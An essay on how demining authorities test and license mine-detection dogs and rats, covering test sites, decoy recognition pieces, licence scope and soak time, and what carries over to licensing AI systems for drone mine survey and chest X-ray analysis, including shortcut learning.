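# Certifying Mine-Detection Animals, and What Carries Over to Licensing AI Systems

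## How animals detect mines and who licenses them

Mine-detection animals are dogs and rats that find buried explosives by smell. They work in humanitarian demining, the civilian effort to find and remove landmines and unexploded munitions left by war. International standards call for a public authority to test each animal on hidden targets before it searches a real minefield, and to license the animal and its handler together for stated tasks and a limited time. The licence is based on test performance because nobody can tell from an animal's nose or brain how often it will miss a mine. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also cannot yet tell from a system's internals how often it will fail, so demining is a useful comparison for proposals to license AI for work in which mistakes injure people.

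The standards now use the term animal detection system (ADS) for the animals, handlers, supervisors, equipment and procedures that together detect explosives by scent. The ADS unit is the part that enters the minefield, and consists of one animal and its handler working under site management.

### From scent to indication

Molecules from a buried mine's explosive and casing leak into the soil, and some reach the surface, where an animal can smell them. McLean, Sargisson and Mansfield (2005), in *Detection of Landmines by Dogs*, sampled soil above mines in a test field near Kabul and most often found TNT, the related compound 2,4-DNT, and RDX, another military explosive. The amount of scent available changes with the weather. Cold keeps the molecules from evaporating and water in the soil holds them back, while heat releases more scent but tires the dog. Evans, in *A Brief History of Mine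 Detection Dogs*, mentions a 1974 study which proposed that dogs also respond to human scent and disturbed earth.

Before a dog starts, deminers open safe lanes, at least two metres wide in South Sudan, and mark out the ground between them in boxes, normally 10 metres by 10. The handler stays on safe ground, keeps the dog in sight and sends it across the box in overlapping lines. Afghan dogs at the time of the Kabul study worked lines of eight metres. When an animal detects a target, it gives a trained response called an indication. A dog sits or lies down near the spot, and a rat scratches at the ground. The handler marks the spot and a human deminer takes over. The South Sudan National Mine Action Authority's *National Technical Standards and Guidelines* (2025) require the deminer to investigate a circle with a radius of at least 1.25 metres around the indication, and a larger or shifted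 circle if the wind may have carried the scent.

An animal's licence can cover finding mines but not clearing them. The Lebanon Mine Action Center's *Guide for the use of Mine Detection Dogs (MDD)* (2023) calls the term "MDD clearance" a misnomer because a dog cannot clear anything. People have to pinpoint the mine, expose it and destroy it.

### Why use animals at all

Metal detectors, the obvious alternative to animals, miss mines that contain almost no metal and give too many signals on old battlefields, where metal is abundant. An animal that responds to explosive has neither problem. British army researchers compared the two in early 1943 on a kilometre of road with ten targets. As Evans recounts, three dogs found nine of the targets in 32 minutes, while a soldier with a detector found four in 22 minutes. The detector could not find the Schützenmine 42, a German mine with very little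 metal.

Detectors have improved since 1943, but the older tools still have limits. McLean and colleagues cite trials in which prodders, the rods that deminers push into the soil by hand, became unreliable below seven centimetres even in ideal conditions. They also cite trials in which the reliability of metal detectors fell steeply at depths much shallower than 13 centimetres, then the default clearance depth in the international standards. The case for animals is that they fail in different ways from the other tools. Dogs do badly in dense or thorny vegetation, in strong wind, and on ground soaked in explosive residue. The Lebanon Mine Action Center forbids their use where it expects tripwires.

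Animals do two kinds of work, technical survey and clearance. The *Glossary of mine action terms, definitions and abbreviations* (2003, later amended), from the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS), defines technical survey as collecting evidence with detectors, animals or machines about where contamination is and where it is not. It defines clearance as removing or destroying every hazard in a specified area to a specified depth. Survey became important in Bosnia in 1996, where there were 16,000 suspected areas and nobody could have paid to clear all of them in full. *Mine Detection Dogs* (2003), a book from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), names dogs and machines as the two obvious candidates for shrinking those areas. Much of a dog's value in survey comes from identifying ground that is probably empty because the dog walked it and gave no indication.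 That probability depends on how often the dog misses mines.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss, or false negative, is a target that the animal does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the animal indicates a target where there is none. The detection rate is the share of targets present that the animal reports, or one minus the miss rate. As an invented example, suppose a dog searches a box of 100 square metres, ten of which have mines under them.

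| | Mine present | No mine |
|---|---|---|
| Dog indicates | 9 detections | 3 false alarms |
| Dog does not indicate | 1 miss | 87 correctly passed |

The detection rate is 9/10, or 90 percent, so the miss rate is 10 percent. The false alarm rate is 3/90, or about 3 percent of the empty squares.

Real minefields are usually much emptier than this box. If the same dog searches a hectare (10,000 square metres) containing the same ten mines, and both rates hold, it finds nine mines, misses one and gives about 333 false alarms. More than nine in ten indications are wrong, but the dog still saves most of the manual work. If a deminer digs the South Sudanese minimum around each indication, a circle of just under five square metres, the total is about 1,700 square metres, roughly a sixth of the hectare. The missed mine leaves a chance of about one in 10,000 that any given square metre without an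 indication hides a mine, down from one in 1,000 before the search.

A false alarm therefore makes immediate extra work for the demining organisation. (After a machine has broken up mines and scattered explosive through the soil, dogs may indicate too often for their search to be of any use, according to the Lebanese guide.) A miss has no immediate effect on the organisation, but it can harm other people, perhaps years later, when a family farms the land or a lorry uses the road. Evans quotes figures from one demining organisation for Herat, in Afghanistan, where dogs had searched for anti-vehicle mines: 17 accidents by November 2010, with 16 people dead and 15 injured. Part of the difficulty was that some of the missed mines were minimum-metal types, which are hard to find with other tools too. But the demining organisation gains from a fast search while other people face the danger from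 missed mines, and this seems a good reason for someone outside the organisation to judge whether the dog is fit to work.

### Who approves what

The International Mine Action Standards (IMAS) are the top-level framework, but they do not license anybody. UNMAS is responsible for them, and a review board of UN agencies, donors, demining companies, charities and national authorities oversees their revision. GICHD's *A Guide to the International Mine Action Standards 2010* (2009) explains that each affected country uses IMAS to write national standards suited to its conditions, and each demining organisation then writes standard operating procedures, which are detailed instructions for its work. Where a country has no functioning authority, the UN or another international body can stand in and apply IMAS directly.

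The national authority, the government body that regulates mine action, makes the licensing decisions. An organisation's claim to follow IMAS is a weak substitute for the authority's approval. Hewitson, of the firm Fenix Insight, points out that organisations routinely call themselves "IMAS compliant" although it is unclear what the phrase means or who is entitled to use it.

In Lebanon, the organisation, its procedures, its dogs and its handlers all need approval, and the Lebanon Mine Action Center's *Guide for the Accreditation of Mine Action Implementing Agencies* (2023) sets out separate certificates for the organisation, the team and the individual. In South Sudan, a dog may deploy only with the handler who took the test with it, and a change in the team requires a new accreditation.

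Licensing a mine-detection dog involves examining an office and its paperwork as well as the dog, because a missed mine may not be the dog's fault. People traditionally blamed the dog, but McLean and colleagues list several possible causes. The handler may have worked a sick animal, the training may have been poor, or the supervisor may have accepted a search pattern with gaps. The organisation may have sent the dog to unsuitable ground, or recent weather may have left no scent that day for any dog to find. A test of the animal's nose would reveal only some of these faults, and most of the others are faults of management.

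The UNMAS glossary defines accreditation as the procedure by which an authority formally recognises a mine action organisation as competent to plan, manage and carry out its work safely and effectively. In practice, authorities also accredit teams, procedures and animals. The word has a different meaning in ISO 9000, the International Organization for Standardization's family of standards on quality management, where an accreditation body approves the certifiers and the certifiers approve the firms. "Licence" is used less consistently in demining. UNMAS uses it only for facilities such as demolition sites, whereas McLean and colleagues write of licensing individual dogs. In Cambodia, CMAA's *Organizational Accreditation and Operational License for Mine Action Operators*, a chapter of the national standards, pairs an accreditation for the organisation with a licence to operate.

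An examiner who knows where ten mines lie can count how many a dog finds, and the count is as objective as it would be for a metal detector. But the examiner cannot assume that the dog will perform the same way next month, or on a wetter morning. The Lebanon Mine Action Center goes further and holds that a machine's reliability can be assessed objectively but an animal's cannot, because too many uncontrollable variables affect it. As a claim about testing, this goes too far. The Lebanese rules fit the weaker claim that a test result may not hold later, since they require accreditation and then a short detection test every working day.

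### How testing began

Armies tested mine dogs from the start, but learned little from the tests about how the dogs would perform in the field. The British formed four dog platoons based on the 1943 trial, in which the targets had been in the road for only a day. In February 1945, one of these platoons helped to clear a minefield and found 212 of the 878 mines and improvised charges in it, about 24 percent. American dogs missed a fifth of the mines at a demonstration in Virginia, but the U.S. Army still sent a company with a hundred dogs to Italy in June 1944. It withdrew the company by September after what Evans calls "substantial" casualties.

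Humanitarian deminers began using dogs in 1989, at first for Afghanistan, and by 2002 about 750 were at work in 23 countries. McLean and colleagues found essentially no published work from before 2000 on the principles by which dogs detect mines, and only one significant review of their humanitarian use, from 1998, which was mostly about operations. Managers therefore relied mostly on their own experience, which varied greatly. The GICHD book reports that organisations disagreed sharply about the dogs' value, sometimes within the same country. Reports of missed mines accumulated, and some agencies stopped using dogs. The HALO Trust, a large demining charity, concluded in 2003 that they were too unreliable to accept.

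In May 1999 the UN asked the GICHD to rewrite the international standards, whose first edition, from 1997, gave no guidance on dogs. That September, at a conference seminar in Ljubljana, people who worked with mine dogs formally recognised for the first time how little anyone knew about the subject. The GICHD then added dogs to the task and formed a working group of practitioners. Many of them distrusted one another and wanted no regulation, and the first meeting was hostile, but by the end of the second the mood had changed completely. Draft standards followed in 2002 and a full revision in 2005. Their central requirement was that individual dogs be externally tested and licensed, but few programmes had the test fields to do this. Afghanistan was still introducing the requirement in 2005, and the Kabul field trial served partly to get dog teams there used to being tested.

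### The order of the steps

Countries differ in detail, but the sequence in the South Sudanese standards is typical of what the 2002 drafts set in motion.

1. The organisation applies, and the authority examines its management, staff records and written procedures, along with the training and health records of each dog.
2. Handler and animal train in the country, on the munitions and the kind of ground they will meet. Lebanon requires at least a month of this for dogs that arrive already trained.
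3. The organisation tests the unit itself and declares it ready.
4. An examiner from the authority watches the unit search a site where test items lie buried at recorded places.
5. If the unit passes, the authority accredits it for stated activities, in South Sudan for 12 months. If it fails, the organisation has to find the cause and correct it before a new test.
6. The authority inspects the unit at work, can suspend it, and tests it again when the approval runs out.

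Licensing an AI system in this sense would take much more than a high score on a public benchmark. For software that flags possible tumours on chest scans, an authority independent of both the developer and the hospital would first examine how the hospital is run and its written procedures, including what a doctor does when the software flags nothing. The authority would then have the doctors who will use the software test one fixed version of it on scans whose diagnoses the authority already knows, and would count misses and false alarms separately. Its approval would name the task and the kinds of patient, and would expire. The parallel with mine detection is close because a tumour, like a mine, is either there or not. For an AI agent that spends a day writing and running code, the examiner would first have to decide what counts as a miss.

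## Deciding what the licence covers

Before anyone buys test items, the authority must decide what it will license and for which work. In South Sudan, the National Mine Action Authority licenses a team of one handler and two dogs to search according to their organisation's written procedures. It tests each dog, but a dog that finds every test item can still fail because of its handler, for instance if the pair leave part of the area unsearched or depart from the procedures. If a change in the team requires a new accreditation, how much of the process the team has to repeat depends on how much has changed.

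### Limits on a dog's licence

A dog learns to report particular scents, so success with one explosive is weak evidence that it will report another. The international standard on animal detection operations, IMAS 09.41 (2020), therefore bars a unit from areas with hazards it has not met in training or testing. South Sudan stocks its test site with the munitions that dogs will meet at work, and requires teams to use samples of those munitions when training in the field. A dog that had passed only on anti-personnel mines would presumably need more training and another test before searching for cluster munitions, the small bomblets that a larger bomb scatters.

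The licence also covers specific tasks. South Sudan lists nine for dogs, including technical survey, clearance, searching suspect roads and checking land that others have cleared. For clearance of mined areas, it specifies low and medium density, presumably because a dog may struggle to tell targets apart when they lie close together.

A detection rate that is good enough for survey can be too low for clearance. If a dog crossing a row of mines during a survey misses one, it may still find the next, and finding any one of them is enough to mark the ground for clearance. A mine missed during clearance stays in the ground unless a second search finds it, so South Sudan requires more dogs to cover the ground in clearance than in survey. A task can also change while a team is doing it. In battle area clearance, teams remove unexploded munitions from ground where nobody expects mines. If they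 find a mine, they must stop at once and withdraw, and the job becomes mine clearance.

In South Sudan, a team may not work in wind stronger than the wind in which it has detected targets reliably in training or testing. There is no maximum wind speed in figures, so an organisation that wants to search on windy days must first show that its dogs can detect targets reliably in such wind. The examiner should call off a test if the weather is unlike the organisation's normal working conditions.

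Some limits are harder to set in advance. Dense or thorny vegetation leaves gaps in the search and hides the dog from its handler. Teams can cut or burn it first, but smoke can spoil a dog's detection, so freshly burned ground may be no better. A dog can set off a tripwire by walking into it, however good its nose, so Lebanon's ban on dogs where it expects tripwires does not depend on any test result.

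Officials cannot amend a licence every time the wind rises, so the handler has to notice the change and must withdraw a dog whose work is unsatisfactory. The ground where the dog was working does not then count as searched. This is a good reason to license dog and handler together, since the limits would have little effect without someone on the spot to apply them.

### Approving a machine or a design

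The same South Sudanese standards contain a test for tillers and flails. A tiller churns the soil with a toothed drum, and a flail beats it with hammers on spinning chains, so that mines detonate or break up. Examiners first review the operating procedures and the manufacturer's data. The contractor then marks out a 35-metre strip on hard, dry ground, digs a narrow trench across it every five metres, and stands a sheet of chipboard in each of the six trenches, level with the surface. The machine drives over the strip, and the examiners pull out the boards and measure the cuts, which must be at least 13 centimetres deep across the whole width. If they are too shallow, the machine goes over the same boards again, and it must then make the same number of passes at work as it needed in the test. The last stage is a full simulation of field conditions on safe ground.

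The depth test needs no mines because testers can read how deep a machine digs off a board, and depth has a direct mechanical effect on which mines the machine can reach. No similar measurement exists for a dog's sense of smell. Even for machines, South Sudan relies on depth only to a limited extent, since it requires deminers to search all of the ground again afterwards.

South Sudan combines type approval with individual licensing. The authority relies on a test by the manufacturer for evidence that a machine can survive an explosion. It is reasonable to test a sample and trust the design, because testing every machine would mean blowing up the whole fleet. But each machine also needs accreditation on site before it starts work, and it may work only with the tools, on the tasks and in the conditions that this accreditation covers. The operators need accreditation too. South Sudan requires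 at least three tests, which cover the machine's performance under repeatable conditions, its survival, and its ability to work in the environment where it will be used. For guidance on these tests, it refers organisations to IMAS 03.40, the international standard on testing equipment.

Ukraine has a clearer case of type approval. In May 2024, the Ministry of Economy announced in *MV-4 light-weight demining vehicle assembled and localised in Ukraine receives certificate* (2024) that A3tech had a certificate for the MV-4, a small demining machine designed by DOK-ING. A government resolution requires such machines to be certified, and the certificate allowed A3tech to begin industrial production. Tests on the early machines also cover later ones, as long as the factory keeps building the same machine. A kennel cannot produce identical dogs in this way, since even two puppies from one litter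 may turn out very differently.

### Finding mines in drone photographs

Copies of an AI model are more alike than any two machines from a factory, so type approval would seem to be the right choice. The software already used in Ukraine to look for mines in drone photographs is a good test case.

*AI and Non-Technical Survey* (Htut, 2026) describes how the demining organisation Norwegian People's Aid uses one such service, SpotlightAI. A drone flies overlapping lines above suspect land and takes photographs tagged with their positions. The survey team uploads them, and the software marks objects on the surface that look like mines or other munitions. A person then labels each mark as confirmed, suspect or removed, and the team uses the results to help draw the boundary of the hazardous area. By October 2025 the organisation had run more than a million images from 750 survey tasks through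 the service, yielding over 17,625 confirmed points.

The task here is non-technical survey, which means gathering evidence about where munitions are without entering the ground. Missing some of the mines in a field may not matter, because a single confirmed mine may be enough to put the field inside the boundary. Missing all of them is more serious, because if a team finds no evidence of munitions at a site, from photographs or from talking to residents, it recommends that the authorities take the site off the national database. Human review does little to prevent this, since labelling the software's marks as right or wrong removes false alarms but does not recover a mine that the software never marked. To find those mines, somebody would have to look through the unmarked photographs frame by frame, as the staff did before they had the software.

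Licensing this work would require a miss rate, and to measure one the examiner needs targets at known places. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ran such a trial in central Ukraine in May 2024. *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems for Humanitarian Mine Action in Ukraine* (Crowther and Shepel, 2024) reports that seven organisations flew their drones over 1.44 hectares containing 27 real munitions with no explosive in them. All seven used cameras, and some added other sensors, such as magnetometers, which respond to metal. The organisations processed the results with varying amounts of AI and human analysis.

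Crowther and Shepel give percentages for each kind of target. These percentages are possible only if 14 of the 27 items were metal and 13 were plastic, and if 18 were on the surface and nine were buried. Readers can use these counts to work out how many items the two most successful teams found.

| Sensors | Metal (of 14) | Plastic (of 13) | Surface (of 18) | Buried (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
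| Cameras only | 8 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| Cameras and magnetometer | 10 | 7 | 11 | 6 |

The camera team found 16 items in all and the other team found 17, but these similar totals don't show that the two systems suit different jobs. The camera system is better for mines lying in the open and close to useless for buried ones. No team could reliably find buried plastic mines, such as the PMN-2 anti-personnel mine. The figures for buried items are probably too high, because the organisers had to lay everything the day before the trial started and the cameras could pick up the disturbed earth.

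The numbers are also small, so one more buried mine found or missed moves a team's rate by 11 percentage points. Still, they are the right kind of evidence for deciding on a licence, and later evidence from Ukraine is mostly of other kinds. *Ukraine develops AI-powered drone for surveying mined land* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that a drone from the Ukrainian company UADamage surveys 10,000 square metres a day, compared with 100 for a person, with an accuracy of five centimetres. That figure is presumably how close a mark falls to the object, and a system could be that precise about the mines it finds and still miss half of them.

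Productivity figures do not settle the question either. Euromaidan Press's *AI-powered drones deliver 800% productivity surge in Ukraine demining surveys* (2025) takes the figure in its title from an 18-month field study by Norwegian People's Aid. Htut's paper for the same organisation is much more cautious. It compares two survey teams over six weeks in August and September 2025, one with the software and one without. The teams worked almost the same hours and each found two hazardous areas, so by that measure the software did not speed up the work. However, the team with the software mapped 39,072 square metres as hazardous, while the other team mapped 18,655.

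Htut then uses the share of assigned land that each team mapped as hazardous, 4.88 percent for the AI team and 1.71 percent for the other, as a proxy for accuracy, and concludes that the AI team was 2.85 times as accurate. This is a poor proxy because the teams surveyed different villages, and one set may have had more contaminated land. A team that drew its boundaries too generously would also score better, although Htut explains elsewhere in the paper that accurate survey produces tighter boundaries. The AI team also spent 27 person-hours flying drones, compared with 13.5 for the other team, so extra photographs may account for some of its extra finds. Htut acknowledges that the study does not establish causes and calls for larger samples. The software may well help, but the comparison cannot give a miss rate because nobody knew how many munitions were at either team's sites.

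Ukraine regulates much of what surrounds the software. In *State standardization now recognizes the use of UAV and satellite imagery*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a 2024 standard for analysing drone and satellite images in surveys. Another standard, in force since May 2025, sets requirements for training and certifying people who operate demining equipment, including detection equipment, according to the ministry's *Ukraine officially introduces the specialty of UAV operators*. Demining organisations also need a certificate, and assessors visit their teams at work, according to UNDP's *Ukraine launches digital certification for mine action operators on Diia Portal*. The State Scientific Research Institute of Armament and Military Equipment Testing and Certification, which is accredited for machines and clothing, can certify demining machines, as can other accredited bodies. The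 government has opened this work to private bodies as well as state-owned ones, according to *Ministry of Economy and GICHD agreed to create a joint prioritization algorithms* (2025). An image model does not obviously fall into any of these categories.

In another trial, in June 2026, companies and demining organisations tested drones, robots and AI on purpose-built sites representing farmland, forest, towns and battlefields. *Drones, robots and AI trialed in Ukraine's humanitarian demining exercise* (Odessa Journal, 2026) reports that the organisers wanted to see how the tools worked together as well as alone, and that teams had to choose their own tools for two supposedly contaminated areas. An examiner would want to watch something close to this, but the article gives no detection rates.

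### Testing the model and testing the installation

Two copies of an image model will mark the same objects if they are given the same photograph and settings. An authority could therefore test one copy on thousands of known munitions, and all the survey teams could rely on the result. Nobody could afford to test every team separately on that scale. The authority would need this saving because new models are cheap to make. UNDP's *AI for demining* (2025) describes a two-day event in Kyiv in July 2025 where about 50 people worked on some 30,000 images, and the winning team received a mine detector and $2,000 for further work.

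Identical copies of a model have identical faults, though. A dog that ignores one type of mine endangers people on the land it has searched, whereas a model with the same fault will miss that mine for every organisation that uses it. This is a reason to make a type test for AI much harder than a test for one dog.

The test would also have to use photographs from places that didn't supply the training data. Thomas Pingel, a geographer at Binghamton University, told R&D World that scores of 80 or 90 percent are easy to get without this precaution. Pingel's group trained a standard image-recognition algorithm to find the PFM-1, a small plastic mine that aircraft scatter. The researchers then tested the model on a separate set of images, with an inert mine and painted 3D-printed replicas.

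A type test of this kind would still leave out much of what determines whether a survey team misses a mine, because the conditions and the team's work can change while the model stays the same. If the team flies the same camera twice as high, each mine covers a quarter as many pixels. In late summer, grass may hide what was visible in March. The team may also be able to set the software's confidence threshold for marking an object, and a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. The person who reviews the marks may be tired or new to the job.

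Safe Pro, the company behind SpotlightAI, has also put its detection software on Black Widow drones, where it searches live video and sends its detections to military mapping systems, according to dev.ua's *Safe Pro AI tested in Ukraine*. An approval based on still photographs that a person reviews at a desk should not cover this set-up, even if the underlying model is the same.

Models change too. The British Army tested image-analysis tools on dozens of replica mines and other munitions over several weeks, and the Ministry of Defence announced in April 2026 that the tools could be rapidly retrained for new threats and terrain, as Army Recognition reports in *British Army tests AI drone for landmine detection*. Rapid retraining helps an army, but it means that the model in use next month may not be the one the licensing authority tested. A model that has just learned to find a new mine may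 also have become worse at finding an old one.

South Sudan's rules for machines suggest how to divide the testing. An independent laboratory would do the large, expensive test once for each version of the model, with separate results for surface and buried targets, for metal and plastic, and for different kinds of ground. Each survey organisation would then take a much smaller acceptance test with its own drone, camera, flying height, settings and reviewers, on ground similar to what it will survey. A small test cannot measure a miss rate precisely, but it can catch an out-of-focus camera or a threshold set far too high. After a change, the organisation would repeat as much of the test as the change warranted, as South Sudan requires when a dog team changes.

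The obvious objection to a second test is its cost. Many demining organisations are small, and testing each one again means more sites, examiners and waiting. Crowther and Shepel's proposal for a permanent or semi-permanent testing facility in Ukraine would help with some of this, because organisations could bring their equipment to targets already in the ground. The acceptance test also seems the wrong place to save money, because the errors it is meant to catch are ordinary ones that can still occur after a perfect laboratory score.

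For AI systems that work with text, the installation includes the operator's written instructions to the model, called the prompt, and the tools and databases the operator connects to it. Two hospitals might use the same language model to pick out urgent messages from patients. One tells it to flag anything doubtful and gives it access to medical records. The other tells it to keep the number of flags down and shows it only the message. The second hospital will probably miss more emergencies. A type approval could support both licences with evidence about the model, but it could not replace a test at each hospital. General-purpose agents are even harder to license because their users keep giving them new tasks.

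### Intended purpose and operational design domain

AI regulation and driverless cars each have an established term for part of what a dog's licence does. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses "intended purpose", which means the use a provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The term is broad enough to cover everything in a dog's licence. A provider could limit a system to surface-laid mines, open farmland and non-technical survey.

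In South Sudan, the authority decides what a dog may do after watching it work. Under the AI Act, however, the provider writes the description of the system's purpose and, for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, also assesses whether the system meets the requirements. (Mine detection is not on that list, and Ukraine is not in the Union, so the comparison is only with the Act's method.) The provider's interests in how it words the description are largely unrelated to what anyone has tested. It wants a description wide enough to attract customers, but it also has some interest in a narrow one, because a customer who puts a system to a high-risk use outside its stated purpose can take on the provider's legal duties.

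Under the Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but a change does not count as substantial if the provider planned it and the original assessment covered it. A licence for mine-detection software could treat retraining the same way. The authority would approve a procedure for adding a new type of mine, and the provider could then follow it without a new assessment. The procedure would include a fixed set of old targets on which the retrained model must do at least as well as before.

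The term "operational design domain" comes from driverless cars. SAE International, the engineering body that standardised it, uses it to mean the conditions in which designers built a driving system to work, such as types of road, weather and time of day. An approval can then allow a driverless taxi on city streets but not on freeways. Similarly, a dog may work only in winds in which it has proved reliable. When a car designed to drive without human backup leaves its domain, it has to bring itself to a safe condition, for example by stopping, whereas a dog's handler makes that decision for it.

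Image software may have neither safeguard. A model that learned from photographs of bare fields will also process photographs of tall grass, and if it marks nothing, the result looks the same as the result for a field without mines. Drones normally record the camera and the height with each photograph, so the service could refuse images outside the limits of the approval. Grass and snow are harder to check automatically, so a person might have to confirm the ground conditions before the software runs.

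With both ideas in it, a licence for a Ukrainian survey organisation could specify:

- **Model:** one numbered version, with any retraining under the approved procedure.
- **Images:** still photographs from named cameras, up to the greatest height in the acceptance test.
- **Ground:** open land with short vegetation and no snow.
- **Targets:** listed munitions on the surface, and no buried mines.
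- **People:** reviewers who took part in the acceptance test or have since passed the same test.
- **Use:** adding evidence of contamination to a non-technical survey.

The last line would probably cause the most argument. It would let a team draw a hazardous area around mines the software had found, but not treat an absence of marks as evidence that a field was safe. Survey organisations would lose some of the benefit, because they could not use the software to rule land out. The authority could widen the licence once the organisation had tested its whole system on known targets in the same conditions and shown how often it missed a mine.

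## Building a test site with known targets

Once an authority has decided what a licence will cover, it needs a test site where it knows the targets' positions. A real minefield is unsuitable because nobody knows in advance how many mines it contains, so the authority buries targets itself and records where they are. For the results to indicate how the dogs will perform in later work, the site has to resemble the land they will search, and only the scent of the munitions should distinguish the targets from the surrounding ground.

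### Choosing and laying out the ground

In South Sudan, the National Mine Action Authority tests dogs at approved sites, which should match the working environment as closely as possible. The country has both dry plains and large swamps, so one site can hardly represent all of it. The examiner cannot control the weather and can only wait for a suitable day. A team that has not finished by evening may continue the next day, possibly in different conditions.

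Each dog searches between 400 and 800 square metres, or four to eight boxes of the usual size, so a handler with two dogs may need 1,600 square metres. APOPO, a charity that trains dogs and rats to find mines, describes a Cambodian test in April 2025 in which each team searched four boxes of that size. A large area is useful because a working dog spends most of its time on ground with nothing in it. If the authority put all its targets in one box, it would not learn whether the dog keeps searching properly when it finds nothing. Even four boxes are probably much less than a day's work. A dog in Lebanon may normally work for up to five hours a day, and a test of this size provides little evidence of how well it searches in the fifth hour.

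The dog also has to be ready for the site's conditions, or it might fail only because it has never worked in such heat. This is presumably why the Lebanon Mine Action Center schedules its month of acclimatisation before the test. South Sudan offers teams at least two weeks in practice boxes outside the test site.

### Real munitions, depth and soak time

In Lebanon, the targets must be real examples of the munitions that the dogs will look for. A dog has little to detect in a mine without explosive, but an instrument that responds to metal can be tested on inert munitions. DAGCAP (2026), the US military's accreditation programme for firms that use instruments to tell buried munitions from scrap, requires a witnessed demonstration. Firms can give it at a standing test site at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The munitions in that site's calibration lanes are inert, according to *Work Plan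 Demonstrator's Operations* (2008).

Real munitions have a drawback too. IMAS 09.42, an earlier international standard on testing dogs, warned that a test mine without its detonator leaks odour more freely than a complete one. The test may therefore be easier for the dog than its real work.

The Lebanese rules also call for targets at different depths, to match the depths the dogs must search. If every target were buried five centimetres down, a dog that couldn't smell anything deeper would pass.

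Both countries want targets buried at least three months before a test. South Sudan takes this minimum from IMAS 07.31, the current international standard on testing animals. Testing with freshly buried mines can make a dog seem better or worse at finding mines than it is. Digging leaves loose soil and human scent on the surface, so a dog may find the hole without smelling the mine. British reports from the Second World War noted that dogs found recently laid mines more easily. But explosive molecules need time to rise through the soil, so a dog that has learned to ignore digging may have almost nothing to smell and may fail unfairly. Both problems should be smaller after three months.

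Many real mines have been in the ground for decades, though, and three months may be too short for test targets to resemble them. Under the South Sudanese rules, the period depends on what teams are likely to meet, and organisations are to vary the soak time of training targets in the same way. The wait also makes a test site slow to change, because moving a target restarts the three months. But if the authority leaves every target in place, dogs and handlers who come back every year may remember where the targets are. One solution is to bury more targets than any single test needs and use different boxes each time.

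### Markers and decoys

A plastic mine that has spent a year under grass is hard to find again, even for the people who buried it. Lebanon therefore asks the builders of a test site to map each box, drive metal poles into the ground at its corners, and measure the distance and compass bearing from at least one corner to a fixed reference point. They also record the position of every target and give the authority a copy. Small errors on the map matter because South Sudan, for example, accepts an indication only within a metre of the target. If the map is half a metre out, the examiner will wrongly fail some dogs and wrongly pass others.

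The builders also put a small piece of metal under the middle of each target so that someone with a metal detector can find the target later. The Lebanese standard calls this a recognition piece. It can be a length of steel reinforcing rod and should weigh no more than 15 grams, which is about two and a half centimetres of a rod ten millimetres thick.

Every mine now has a steel recognition piece with it, so a dog that had learned to smell the steel, or the scent of the people who cut it, would find every target, and the examiner would mistake it for an excellent mine detector. The builders therefore bury extra recognition pieces in places with no target. If a dog sits down beside one of these, the examiner knows that something other than explosive has attracted it.

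Lebanon doesn't set a number of decoys, but the number can decide whether a dog passes. South Sudan passes a dog that finds every target and gives no more than three false indications. Under that rule, a dog that responded only to steel would pass on a site with three decoys but fail on one with four. An examiner could also treat an indication at a decoy as more serious than other false alarms, because it suggests that the dog has learned the wrong thing. Burying decoys disturbs the soil too, so decoys buried on the same day as the targets also test whether the dog is responding to disturbed soil.

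Even with decoys, a Lebanese test box lacks one combination:

| | Steel in the ground | No steel |
|---|---|---|
| **Mine** | Every target | No example |
| **No mine** | Extra recognition pieces | The rest of the box |

A dog that had learned to use both scents might do worse on a mine with no steel under it. To find out, the authority would have to bury some targets without recognition pieces, and the plastic ones would be the hardest to find again.

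### Models that learn the marker

AI researchers call the same fault shortcut learning. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines it as relying on an accessible cue that does not represent the intended relation, so that the model fails when the cue is absent. A spurious correlation differs in that it can exist in the data without the model using it. The correlation between the mines and the steel under them is spurious, but a dog has learned a shortcut only if it responds to the steel.

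The best-known medical example involves pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows clearly on an X-ray. A model meant to find collapsed lungs may learn to find the tube instead. It would then do well on patients already being treated but miss some who still need treatment.

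Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, set up this situation deliberately. They trained a simple classifier, on top of an existing X-ray model, with 1,152 images. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of lung and drain. The classifier was right 33.3 percent of the time on its worst combination, which is worse than chance. When the training images covered all four combinations equally, the same kind of classifier reached 56.0 percent on its worst combination. That is still poor, so the shortcut explains only part of the errors. But if the test set had matched the first training set's mix of images, a model that looked only for drains would have scored 100 percent.

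The test patients with a drain and a healthy lung serve the same purpose as the extra recognition pieces. Those with a collapsed lung and no drain provide the combination missing from the Lebanese box.

Models that hospitals could download show the pattern too, though less reliably. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. Five did better when the patients with pneumothorax had drains, by between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a new classifier on top of one of the six and found a much smaller gap. The chance that it ranked a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without.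 For an older model, they cite 0.940 and 0.770. None of these gaps is conclusive by itself, because doctors tend to drain the larger collapses, which may also be easier to see.

Pedersen and colleagues also found mistakes in the labels, which software had assigned to record which healthy lungs had drains beside them. Of five images they inspected by eye, three showed a drain but were labelled "no drain". Such errors weaken an X-ray test in the same way that a badly drawn map weakens a dog test.

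Testers can plant decoys only for cues that somebody has thought of. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which models predicted patients' race from medical images in which human experts could see no sign of it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes tracking every possible false cue in medical data as impractical. Fel and colleagues asked a language model to describe 120 internal features of the X-ray model and score how likely each was to be a false cue. It picked out drains, but also heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. A tester could turn such a list into decoys if the developer allows access to the model's internals.

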